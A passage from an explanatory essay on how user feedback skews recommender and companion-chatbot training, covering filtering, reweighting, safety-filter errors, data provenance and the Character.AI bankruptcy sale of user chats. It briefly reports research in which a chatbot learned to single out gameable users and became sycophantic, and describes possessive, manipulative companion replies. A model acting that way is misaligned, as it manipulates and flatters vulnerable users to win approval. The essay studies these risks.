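Removing harmful items may not prevent harm either. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) analyses a system that never recommends harmful content, though users can find it elsewhere. If the system assumes that tastes are fixed, penalising harm doesn't change what it should recommend, because the most clickable safe items already give users the least reason to look elsewhere. But those items can make harmful content more attractive if they gradually change what users like. A companion app could have the same problem if a filter removed openly cruel replies but left jealous ones that made cruelty seem romantic.

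Popularity can also change which tastes a system records. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 rounds of film recommendations. They started with a million real ratings from 6,040 people, and about 75% of the ratings came from men. In each round, simulated users accepted some recommendations, and the system added those films to their profiles.

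The three recommendation methods that Mansoury and colleagues tested increasingly favoured popular films, and the range of recommended films narrowed. Women's profiles moved towards the original average, which mostly reflected men's ratings, while men's profiles moved slightly away from it. Women's profiles also changed more from their own starting points. The profiles shifted partly because a simulated user's chance of accepting a film depended on its position in the list, not on whether the user would like it, so profiles were bound to fill up with whatever the system recommended. The researchers make clear that the women's recorded tastes had changed, not their real ones.

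The distinction also matters for companion logs. If Tobias flirts with everyone, the log may make it look as if nearly all his users came for romance.

### The amplification paradox

Simulations can show what would happen if people's tastes and choices worked in a certain way. Evidence from real platforms is less alarming than the results of many simulations, though researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

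Automated audits of YouTube have found that a program that blindly follows recommendations is shown increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false videos. But studies of real people's browsing records found that recommendations were not the main source of attention to extreme videos. People often reached these videos from other websites, and the videos did not feature heavily in long sessions driven by recommendations. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, call this mismatch the amplification paradox and offer a possible explanation.

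They simulated 600 users across the political spectrum and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. Extreme items appealed strongly to a few users and very little to everyone else. The recommender suggested items that similar users had consumed. In one simulation, users picked recommendations at random, as an audit program would. For those who began with a single far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. Users who started elsewhere also saw more and more extreme items.

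In the other simulation, users chose according to their own tastes. Those who started in the centre rarely saw or chose extreme items. Even those who started on the far right did not, on average, choose more of them than if they had picked freely from the whole catalogue. By that standard, the recommender reduced consumption of extreme content. The audits and the browsing records could therefore both be accurate, because an audit program follows recommendations that most people would ignore.

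The explanation is plausible, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof and did not test other settings. They also held tastes fixed, which rules out the gradual change that Jiang and colleagues assumed. And an average across users could hide a small group that recommendations do affect, just as average ratings hid the gameable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

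Audits are more realistic when each bot starts with a real person's watch history. For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), researchers created more than 150 Google accounts and reset them by erasing their watch histories. Each bot first watched videos that a real person had watched, for half as long as the person had, so that YouTube's recommendations would reflect that person's interests. This tests what YouTube recommends to an established viewer better than using a new account does. But bots don't have tastes, so this method can't measure whether recommendations change people's tastes.

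The paradox is a reason not to test companion apps with a program that plays an always agreeable user. Such a program might follow Tobias into a dark scene that most people would leave or redirect. But a test with only cautious users would miss the people who encourage him.

### How far the comparison holds

A recommender can only show content that somebody has made, and extreme videos may be scarce or hard to find. A companion chatbot can write a violent or degrading scene on request and adapt it to each reaction, so the feedback loop with an individual user may be stronger. New content also offers less protection than it does in a recommender, because a chatbot's wording can vary while its behaviour stays the same. Tobias, for example, may never write the same sentence twice and still respond with jealousy every time the user mentions their sister.

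Training can teach a model a general habit, which it then applies in new situations and sometimes takes further. For example, the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to give worse replies than any in its filtered data. The theory of repeated selection also leaves this out, because it assumes that training only changes how common replies are, and that the first model could already have written all of them.

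Most recommenders adjust to each user separately, while a companion app may serve all its users with one model. A YouTube viewer who watches hundreds of violent videos mainly changes their own recommendations. But if a few thousand people give hearts to possessive replies, the next version of Tobias may become more possessive with everybody. A shared model is therefore more likely to spread one group's taste to other users, as happened with the Nerdy personality's goblins.

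Sharing one model among many users can also dilute extreme tastes, because each user's reactions have little influence on it. But the simulated chatbot that singled out gameable users was also a single model shared by everyone, so this protection is incomplete.

Chatbots also go through far fewer rounds than recommenders, which can respond to each click. Some of Jiang and colleagues' simulations ran for 20,000 steps, whereas Nie and colleagues describe only fifteen versions of Meta's characters. Fifteen rounds are still enough for a strong preference to matter. In the simple model, a kind of reply that starts at 5% would reach 96% with a *w* of 1.5, but only 18% with a *w* of 1.1, and other influences could easily hide the smaller change.

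Developers can also notice and correct problems between rounds. Meta changed the reward after version 12 of its characters, but none of the simulations includes this kind of correction. We therefore shouldn't expect a real companion to follow the simple model's curve for ten rounds.

But developers have to notice the problem first. In November 2025, OpenAI noticed that its models were mentioning goblins more often, but did not find this especially alarming. By the time it retired the Nerdy personality the following March, another model with the same habit was already in development. Anyone can search for the word "goblin", but if Tobias became slightly more jealous with each version, there would be no single word to count, and the users who minded most might already have left and stopped giving feedback.

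## Can filtering and reweighting remove the skew?

Filtering and reweighting can remove some of the skew. A company can correct a distortion whose cause shows up in its records, such as a few users writing most of the messages. It has much more trouble correcting for opinions that are missing from those records.

### Choosing the conversations

Each of the rules that Nie and colleagues published for thinning out Meta's logs works against a particular selection effect.

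| Rule | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Remove near-duplicates | Prompts that many people copy, or one person repeats | Many differently worded requests for the same kind of scene |
| At most 3% of the sample per character | A few hugely popular characters | A hundred similar jealous boyfriends, each below 3% |
| At least 10% first turns | The extra weight of long conversations | The later turns, which still come from people who stayed |
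| Set shares for language, region and purpose | Too much or too little of a category | Any skew within a category |

Nie and colleagues do not list a limit on messages per user, though it would be simple to add. In the invented app with 100 users, ten people wrote 69% of the messages, and 38% of all messages were romantic or sexual. If the company kept ten randomly chosen messages a day from each person, the romantic or sexual share would fall to 14%, the same as the average across users, but the company would discard 1,900 of its 2,900 messages. It could instead keep them all and give each message from a heavy user a twentieth of the weight of other messages.

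Under one of its criteria, Meta prioritizes conversations that the model understood and answered well, because these provide clearer training signals. This adds a selection effect, which another criterion, prompt difficulty, partly offsets.

Meta also filters the pairs of replies used to train its main reward model, limiting how much the two can differ in length and number of emojis. Otherwise the reward model might learn to score a reply higher just for being longer or having more emojis.

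Meta uses predicted user reactions only to help rank candidate replies, which limits how much a flawed signal can change the model in one round. Users' tastes still affect the next model, because it trains on the top-ranked replies.

### What a safety filter throws away

Suppose a log holds a million chats, 2% of them harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful chats and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

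| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Discarded | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Kept | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |

Filtering reduces the harmful share of chats from 2% to about 0.2%. But 73% of the chats it discards are harmless, because the log contains 49 harmless chats for every harmful one.

Filters tend to make their mistakes on the same kinds of chats. Losing 5% of the harmless chats at random would hardly matter, but if 40,000 of the wrongly flagged chats came from the 80,000 in which users described abuse they had suffered, the next model would be trained on only half as many examples of how to respond.

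Even a very accurate filter can give many false warnings when harm is rare. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) evaluates a filter from the health company Verily. About 7% of the test texts involved abuse. The filter correctly passed 99% of the texts that did not, but 11% of its abuse warnings were wrong. If only 1% of the texts in a log involved abuse, the same error rates would make about half the warnings wrong.

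A company that discards a whole conversation over one flagged message will lose long conversations most often. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation of *t* messages is 1 − 0.99^t. That is 4.9% for five messages, the example in *FLAME* (2025), and 63% for 100 messages, about the average length of the Character.AI sessions that users donated to Zhang and colleagues. Real errors are less evenly spread, and in the live product described in *FLAME* the rate per session was only about 1.8 times the rate per message.

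Filtering also removes more text about some groups than others. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four training-data filters and three safety classifiers on sentences from the web. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, all three classifiers and a blocklist of sexual terms flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, flagged 38.1% of transgender mentions and 21.5% of cisgender mentions. A list of slurs flagged cisgender mentions more often, because it contained no terms specific to transgender people.

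Two student annotators in the same study would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. This figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

Whether mentions of women or men are removed more often depends on the filter. An earlier study, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), found that the blocklist of sexual terms removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. But filters that kept text resembling Wikipedia, or web pages popular on Reddit, removed mentions of men more often. Both studies used web pages, so the size of the effect in companion chats is unknown.

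Outsiders usually can't check which filter a company chose. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that descriptions of filtering had become vaguer over time. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and several other models did not mention how their developers filtered harmful text.

The definition of harm matters as much as the filter's accuracy. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026), Google's and OpenAI's moderation models flagged 1% and 2% of the material as unsafe, while Llama Guard flagged 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags fell into its category for specialised advice, which includes medical advice. A company that applied Llama Guard's rules to companion logs could filter out many conversations in which a character gave sensible help.

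Filters can also react to words more than meaning. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested the automatic moderation on Twitch, a live-streaming site. The moderation flagged only 19% of messages that annotators had unanimously called hateful, and about 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no swear words. In another dataset, nearly 73% of the harmless messages it flagged contained swear words. Changing the order of messages never changed its decision. A filter like this would delete harmless role-play with a swearing pirate and keep a manipulative message such as "Forget them. Stay here with me tonight."

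Meta's attempt to filter its heart data failed for a different reason. Filtering barely reduced the bias against refusals that Han and colleagues had found, probably because the data lacked hearts on good refusals, and deleting dangerous answers that users liked doesn't add any. Correcting the labels on refusals worked far better for Peng and colleagues, but it also led to more mistakes on harmless requests.

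Companies can measure what a filter misses by checking a random sample that includes unflagged conversations. For *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians reviewed 600 of 20,000 conversations with a mental-health chatbot called Ash without knowing what the automatic systems had decided. If reviewers find no failures in 600 random conversations, the true rate is below about 3/600, or 0.5%, with 95% confidence. That would not be precise enough for the filter in the example. Harmful chats make up 0.2% of the conversations it leaves in, so a random sample of 600 would contain none about 28% of the time.

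### Finding unreliable users

A company can also judge each person who gives feedback by everything that person has contributed. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on labels from simulated users to recognise unsafe messages. Half of these users were trolls, who gave careless or deliberately wrong labels.

The researchers looked for trolls by training models on part of the data and using them to predict the labels in the rest. They treated labels that contradicted the predictions as suspicious, along with users who had many such labels. The table shows the final classifier's error rate for two kinds of troll. The first kind gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The second kind wrote only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and marked them all as safe.

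| Correction | Usually wrong labels | Disguised unsafe messages marked safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 12% | 28% |
| Remove every bad example, if known | 8% | 5% |

Combining both kinds of removal worked well against ordinary trolls, although only 54% of the examples it removed were bad. The corrections made results worse against the second kind of troll. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of the disguised messages, so little in it contradicted the trolls.

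Heart reactions resemble the second case because a user can use a heart to mark a manipulative reply as good, but not as bad.

Ju and colleagues also tested the approach on 527 messages that people sent to Meta's BlenderBot 3. Scoring each message together with the user's other messages identified bad messages better than scoring each one alone. Unreliable users are a real problem, since crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages in the larger dataset to be poor quality.

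But someone who sincerely enjoys a possessive Tobias isn't a troll. The method might remove this person's feedback if most other users disagreed, and keep it if those users had already left.

### Giving rare reactions more weight

Reweighting keeps the data and changes how much each reaction counts. The standard method, inverse-propensity weighting, divides each recorded reaction by the probability that it would be recorded. A reaction with a 1% chance of being recorded counts 100 times, to account for 99 similar cases in which nobody reacted.

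Suppose two groups of users each send 1,000 messages and get a flirtatious reply to every one. Group A reacts to 10% of the replies, and 80% of those reactions are likes. Group B reacts to 1%, and 20% of those reactions are likes.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Likes among them | 80 | 2 | 82 |
| Weight of each reaction | 10 | 100 | – |
| Weighted reactions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
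| Weighted likes | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The raw approval rate is 82 out of 110, or about 75%. The weighted rate is 50%, which is correct. In general, if *y* is the reaction (1 for a like, 0 for a dislike), *p* is its propensity and *N* is the number of replies, including those without a reaction, the estimate is

approval = (1/N) × sum of y/p over all recorded reactions

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues applied this method to recommender systems in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016). In one test, they used partly simulated film ratings, so they knew every true rating, and revealed about 5% of them. One set of predictions gave five stars to many one-star films. A second set had milder errors, confusing four stars with five. The true average error was 0.102 for the first set and 0.026 for the second, but a plain average over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions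 looked better. People seldom rate films they dislike, so mistakes about those films rarely showed. Weighting the revealed ratings corrected for this and recovered both true values.

Schnabel and colleagues knew the propensities in this test. A company usually has to estimate them, and wrong estimates give wrong weights.

Weighting also makes results less stable. If one of group B's eight dislikes had been a like, the weighted approval rate would have been 55% instead of 50%. If users heart only one message in a thousand, the weights could be much larger. Engineers can cap the weights, which makes the result more stable but brings back some of the bias. They can also combine weighting with a model that predicts the missing reactions. According to Chen and colleagues, this "doubly robust" method is unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are accurate, but performs poorly if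 neither is.

Results for language models are mixed. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used three public datasets with known ratings and hid most of the ratings to imitate users who react only to some replies they like. It then measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained. Plain weighting was worse than no correction on one dataset (5.5% against 11.8%) but slightly better on a safety dataset (59.1% against 55.4%).

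Weighting fell short partly because it still treated every missing reaction as a dislike. Wang and colleagues' own method instead estimates how likely the user was to have liked each reply that got no reaction. It explained 31.1% and 78.7% of the variation on the same two datasets. A chat model trained with the resulting reward model also did better on safety tests than one trained without a correction.

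These gains may not carry over to real heart reactions, because Wang and colleagues simulated theirs. Their proof that the method is unbiased also assumes that its estimated probabilities are correct, which is hard to check. For example, 0.1% of replies would get a heart if users liked half the replies and reacted to one in 500 of those, or if they liked a tenth and reacted to one in 100.

### Where weighting fails

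Suppose the example also has a group C, whose members left because Tobias kept flirting. They would have sent another 1,000 messages, and they like only 5% of flirtatious replies. True approval across the three groups is 35%, but the weighted estimate stays at 50% because the company has no reactions from group C to weight.

Schnabel and colleagues state that every propensity must be above zero. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, proved that unlimited data doesn't help when a system never takes some of the actions a company wants to evaluate. Standard weighting in effect gives those actions a score of zero. If scores run from −1 to 0, zero is the best possible score, so a policy that takes many untested actions can look excellent. In one of their examples, the method may choose a policy with a true score of −0.7 over one with a true score of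 −0.1.

Exposure bias causes the same problem, since reweighting can't recover reactions to replies that Tobias never sent. Sachdeva and colleagues compared three solutions: ruling out untested actions, predicting their scores, and keeping the new policy close to the old one. The last worked particularly well and was easy to use. For a companion chatbot, it would mean changing Tobias's behavior cautiously, which would help little if the old behavior is the problem.

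When only a few members of a group remain, weighting can restore the group's original size but may still misrepresent its opinions. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who started talking to Tobias, 400 found his pleading uncomfortable, and only 50 of them were still there after three weeks. Giving each of the 50 a weight of 8 would make them count as 400, but they may have stayed because they minded the pleading less than the 350 who left. If so, the weighted data would understate the group's discomfort. Reactions from everyone's first day are a better guide, though they can't show what people would think of Tobias after a month.

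Reweighting also fails when users' opinion of a reply affects whether they react to it. Suppose users like half of 1,000 replies, and react to 10% of the ones they like and 2% of the ones they dislike. The company gets 50 likes and 10 dislikes, an approval rate of 83%. It can see that users react to 6% of replies, but giving all 60 reactions the same weight leaves the approval rate at 83%. To recover the true 50%, it needs the separate rates of 10% and 2%, which depend on what the silent users thought.

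Hearts are the extreme case. Every recorded reaction is positive, so approval among reactions is 100% with any weights.

### Asking people at random

The most direct solution is to ask users who don't give feedback. If a company picks replies at random and gets a rating for each, 400 ratings are enough to estimate overall approval to within about 5 percentage points. But if only a fifth of the people asked respond, the company is again relying on people who chose to respond. The company should also draw the sample from everyone who signed up in a given month, including those who have since deleted the app.

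A random survey corrects for differences in who reacts, but users can still rate only the replies Tobias sent. To correct for that, the company has to randomise the replies too. For a small share of messages, it could generate several acceptable replies and send one at random instead of the top-scoring one. Some users would then get the careful question about the sister, and the company would learn what they thought of it.

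Chen and colleagues say that random data can effectively break a feedback loop but harms users' experience and the company's profits. In a companion app, a clumsy random reply could reach someone in distress, so the app would have to run safety checks before choosing a reply at random.

Unbiased ratings are expensive and scarce, so *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use a small number of them to correct the propensities estimated from a much larger biased dataset. This approach seems sensible for companion data too. A few thousand random ratings could not train a large reward model alone, but they could show whether the weights on millions of hearts were badly wrong.

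### Reference data and separate models

Fixed reference data addresses drift over several rounds of training. In the fine-tuning and DPO stages for its characters, Meta mixes in the data it used to fine-tune its general Llama 3.1 model, mainly to preserve general abilities. Nie and colleagues do not report the proportion, so we can't compare it with the thresholds in the theory of repeated selection.

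Meta's other anchor is the penalty that keeps a model close to an earlier version during reinforcement learning. But that version is a running average of the starting model and later checkpoints, so the anchor moves as training goes on. Reference data also preserves whatever balance it started with, so a sample taken from heavy users would keep the model tuned to their tastes.

Even with the general data mixed in, the characters lost some abilities. Version 7, based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the general model. On a programming test it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0%, while on a broad test of knowledge the gap was only about four points. Meta built version 7 before the public launch, so the public's reactions did not cause these losses. They came from specialising in social chat, which is a practical reason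 to keep a companion model separate from one that helps with homework.

Separate models are also safer, because behavior learned in one setting can spread to others. Williams and colleagues' chatbot became more sycophantic about politics after training only on therapy-style talk, and goblin references in OpenAI's models spread well beyond the Nerdy personality. If the company also keeps the training data separate, behavior that companion users reward has no direct route into the general assistant. Separating the data requires labels that record which product each conversation came from.

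Training separate models keeps the skew out of the general assistant but leaves it in the companion. A lonely person using the companion still gets a model trained on other companion users' hearts, and the developer has to pay for two sets of training and tests. The two uses also overlap, since many people use a general assistant for company and ask a companion for medical or family advice. Nie and colleagues did not test separate models against a shared one, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

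### Testing with susceptible users

Whatever a company does to its data, it can test the finished model by simulating conversations with the people most likely to come to harm. This reveals problems much faster than checking a random sample of conversations, which includes few of these people.

The tests have to resemble real chats. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) tested six assistants on the same signs of mental health problems, either together in one message or scattered through an everyday conversation. Four of the assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, met the standard set by experienced support workers in 26–59% of cases when the signs came together, but in only 3–6% when they were scattered. Companion users often reveal their troubles gradually, so a company that tested only single messages would greatly overestimate how well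 such a model protects them.

Testers also have to guess what distinguishes susceptible users. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to identify them by their favourite colour, and a test built around words like "lonely" or "gullible" would miss that. A company can reduce the guesswork by basing the simulated users on its own logs and comparing how the old and new versions of the chatbot answer the same people.

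Automatic judges make large tests practical, but they need checking. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), which compares two ways of checking mental-health chatbots, a Llama model raised false crisis alarms 28.4% of the time, and a system built on clinicians' rules did so 48.1% of the time. The Llama model also called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline, in 55 of 65 replies that already contained one. When prompted only to identify what those 55 replies contained, it found the resource in 54. A judge may therefore be more dependable when asked whether Tobias told the user to stay than when asked whether his reply was safe.

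## Where did the conversations come from, and who may train on them?

Many of these corrections depend on facts that aren't in the text of a conversation, such as which product the user was talking to. Those facts belong to the data's provenance, the record of where and whom the data came from, what consent was given, and what the company did to it.

### What a useful record holds

The table shows what a company might record for the message about the sister's wedding. The entries are invented.

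| Field | Entry | What it lets the company do |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Companion app, character Tobias | Keep companion chats out of other models |
| Model version | Version 6 wrote the reply | Tell a change in the model from a change in its users |
| Age status | Declared 19 when writing, not verified | Leave out messages written by minors |
| Consent terms | Privacy policy of 3 March, training setting on | Check whether it may train on the message |
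| Signal type | Heart, then another message after four minutes | Weight each kind of reaction separately |
| Filters and sampling | Passed the privacy filter, one of 50 similar messages kept | Estimate the message's propensity |
| Deletion requests | None so far | Remove the message and its copies later |

The age and consent entries have to record the user's age and consent when they wrote the message, because both can change. Someone who wrote to Tobias at 17 may now have an adult's account, and someone who turned off training in June may have allowed it in May.

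The company also has to keep the record attached to everything it makes from the message. After rejection sampling, for example, the fine-tuning set can contain the user's words next to an answer the user never saw. If the user asks the company to delete the chat, the company has to find that copy too. A random identifier can link the copies without using the user's name, although anyone who can match identifiers to accounts can still find out who the user is.

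### What mixing destroys

Suppose a company pools 1,000 hearts, 900 from its companion app and 100 from its general assistant. Pleased users give a heart one time in 20 in the companion app, but one time in 500 in the assistant, where the button is hidden in a menu. The 900 hearts therefore represent 18,000 pleasing replies, and the 100 represent 50,000. The companion app supplied 90% of the hearts but only about 26% of the pleasing replies. The company can correct this by giving each assistant heart 25 times the weight, but only if the data records which product each heart came from.

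A company can't reliably recover the labels from the text. Suppose 20% of a mixed dataset is romantic, including 4% of the chats that aren't from the companion product. Companion chats might make up a quarter of the dataset, with 68% of them romantic, or half of it, with 36% of them romantic. A filter for romance would find the same number of chats in both cases. It would also delete romantic stories that people wrote with the general assistant and keep every companion chat where Tobias was possessive about something other than love.

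A company can't remove one person's influence from a finished model, even with perfect records. A heart from that person helps train a reward model, which then scores thousands of replies that contain none of the person's words, and those replies train the chat model. With good records, the company can identify which models the heart affected and which earlier version it would have to retrain from to remove that influence.

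### What companies disclose

Public documents seldom give this kind of detail. Stanford researchers compared the privacy policies of six leading developers and found that all six train on users' chats by default (Stanford HAI, *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*). Some keep the chats indefinitely. Most let users opt out, but some don't.

Anthropic's *Model training notice* lists chats among its sources of training data if the user has opted in to training, submitted them as feedback, or written something flagged as breaking the usage policy. Anthropic was also one of the six developers that the Stanford study described as training on chats "by default". When Anthropic asked its existing users to choose in 2025, the training switch was already on, so both "opted in" and "by default" can describe a user who clicked "accept" without changing it.

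OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code section 3111* describes datasets of trillions of tokens and acknowledges that some may include personal information. This description is too broad for a researcher to work out what share of the data came from people seeking companionship, though users can learn from it that their chats might be used for training.

Character.AI trains on users' interactions, and that data may contain personal information, according to the company's own training documentation as described by Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. *Does Character.AI train on your data?*, BAA Atlas' third-party summary of the company's policies, reports that users in the UK and the European Economic Area can turn training off, but only for new content. Terms.Law, a site that reviews such policies, found no opt-out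 available to all users.

Opt-outs add another selection effect. If a tenth of British users turn training off and Americans can't, the training data becomes slightly more American. The users who opt out may also be the ones who have the most private conversations, or just the ones who read settings pages. A company can measure this by recording how many people opt out in each country each month, without keeping what they wrote.

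### Character.AI goes bankrupt

The question of who may use companion chats came before a court on 12 October 2026, when Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware. The company proposed to sell or license substantially all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed legal costs, difficulty becoming profitable and investors' worries about lawsuits, KQED reported in *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* Adams also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

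The data covers the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), citing the office's announcement, adds that each chat is linked to a user profile and that the data includes risk scores for users the company had flagged.

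Many of these people have probably stopped using the app. Character.AI reported 12 million monthly users worldwide, so even if all of them were American and had one account each, at least 9 million US accounts would be inactive. The archive for sale therefore includes many former users' conversations, which are nearly absent from fresh feedback data. Former users are also the least likely to see a notice in the app or change a setting.

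The company's privacy policy contained the line "we do not sell personal information", according to the attorneys general, but the company argued that the policy already allowed a transfer like this one. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Trustee's filing quotes a chatbot assuring a user that it would share nothing "unless you give the okay". This improvised promise may have affected what people were willing to write, even though it isn't a privacy policy.

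The wording of the policy matters because US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data when a company's policy forbids passing it to outsiders. The company can then sell the data only in a way that is consistent with the policy, or after a privacy ombudsman has been appointed and a judge has approved the sale. Before approving it, the judge must consider the circumstances and find that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) reports that the Trustee also asked Character.AI to document earlier versions of its policy and how it had told users about changes. This information belongs in the consent field of a provenance record, and the company would have to reconstruct it for everyone who signed up under an older policy.

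At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon did not require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November. Her remit covers accounts, chats and AI-related assets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), which cites North Carolina's attorney general. Thomson is to report privacy problems and propose protections before any sale. An ombudsman advises the court but can't veto a sale, so the judge will decide how much protection users get.

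### What the buyer gets

Character.AI divided its assets between two buyers. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, but not to users' chats. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the licence covers code for training and safety but not finished models.

Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC on 14 November as the opening bidder for the app, models and accounts. The buyer had registered as a company the day before. It offered $10 million in cash and signed a contract two days later.

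The states had already set nine conditions for any buyer, including that it honour users' opt-outs, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026). *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI's template contract contained none of them. The signed contract added promises from Character.AI to the buyer about users' consent, age checks and minors, but these expire when the sale closes, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). The signed contract also requires a court order that moves the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties".

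In one promise to the buyer, Character.AI said it had records identifying, in material respects, where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents and policies applied. Jones, who learned of this from the states' filings, argues that someone should examine those records before a sale. This seems right, since examining them could settle questions that outsiders can only argue about. The buyer may also have little recourse for incomplete records if the promise lapses at closing.

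On 20 November, the coalition of states, which had grown to 41 plus the District of Columbia, asked the court to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale. The states argue that their laws bar the sale of users' personal information, particularly chats that are sensitive or that people wrote as minors (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

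Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December, and Character.AI announced the result the next day. The winning bid was $24.7 million in cash, or more than $32 million with other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that an investment fund, Octave Fund I, backs the buyer. If the deal fails, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

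In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It argues that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, will keep the app running, and that users can keep their characters and chat histories only if the data moves with the app. This is a fair point, because many users would be distressed to lose a companion they had talked to for years. The company also says the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or the associated data.

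That is a large concession, but its effect depends on how the company applies it. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, so most of the conversations at issue are at least a year old, and many of the users who wrote them have since turned 18. A rule based on users' present age would allow those chats, although the states' objection covers anything people wrote as minors. Minors who gave a false birth date also look like adults in the records.

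The buyer is acquiring Character.AI's models, and if the company trained them on minors' chats, excluding minors' accounts from the deal won't change what the models learned. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model without getting the parental consent required for children under 13.

### May the buyer train on the chats?

Nothing in the terms reported so far stops the buyer from training on the conversations. According to Hong, the November contract put no limits on how the buyer could use the data after closing, and the company's announcement of the final deal does not mention training. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain Character.AI's privacy standards, but Character.AI trained on chats under those standards.

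California's privacy law partly supports the company's view of the transfer. Handing over personal data as part of a business in bankruptcy does not count as a "sale" if the new owner uses the data in keeping with the law. The new owner must notify users before using their data in a way that materially conflicts with what they were promised. Continuing to train Character.AI's own models might not count as a change. Using the chats to train an unrelated assistant, or licensing them to another developer, would be much harder to defend. The attorneys general maintain that the sale is illegal under federal and California law.

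Judge Shannon could settle the matter by writing a limit on training into the sale order. But under the November contract, the order must not impose obligations the buyer hasn't accepted, so a strict limit could endanger the deal. The judge is due to hear arguments on 7 and 8 December 2026. As of 6 December, the court had approved neither transaction.

### Iruda and Replika

South Korea had already dealt with a company that built a chatbot from intimate messages. In December 2020, Scatter Lab launched Iruda, which had the persona of a 20-year-old student. People had uploaded their KakaoTalk conversations to two of the company's earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love, to have their relationships analyzed. Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from about 600,000 users, to develop Iruda, without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. Iruda picked its replies from a database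 of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties.

In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. The apps' terms had mentioned developing new services, but the commission held that people who wanted advice about a partner could not have expected this to include building a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent. By the time of the fine, the company had withdrawn Iruda and announced it would destroy the chatbot's database and model.

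The decision is closely relevant to companion logs because it ties consent to a purpose. A user who lets an app remember a family quarrel so that Tobias can ask about it tomorrow hasn't obviously agreed to have the next version of Tobias trained on it. The case also involved people who never used the apps, since an uploaded conversation between a couple contains both partners' messages. The wedding chat similarly contains details about a sister who never signed up.

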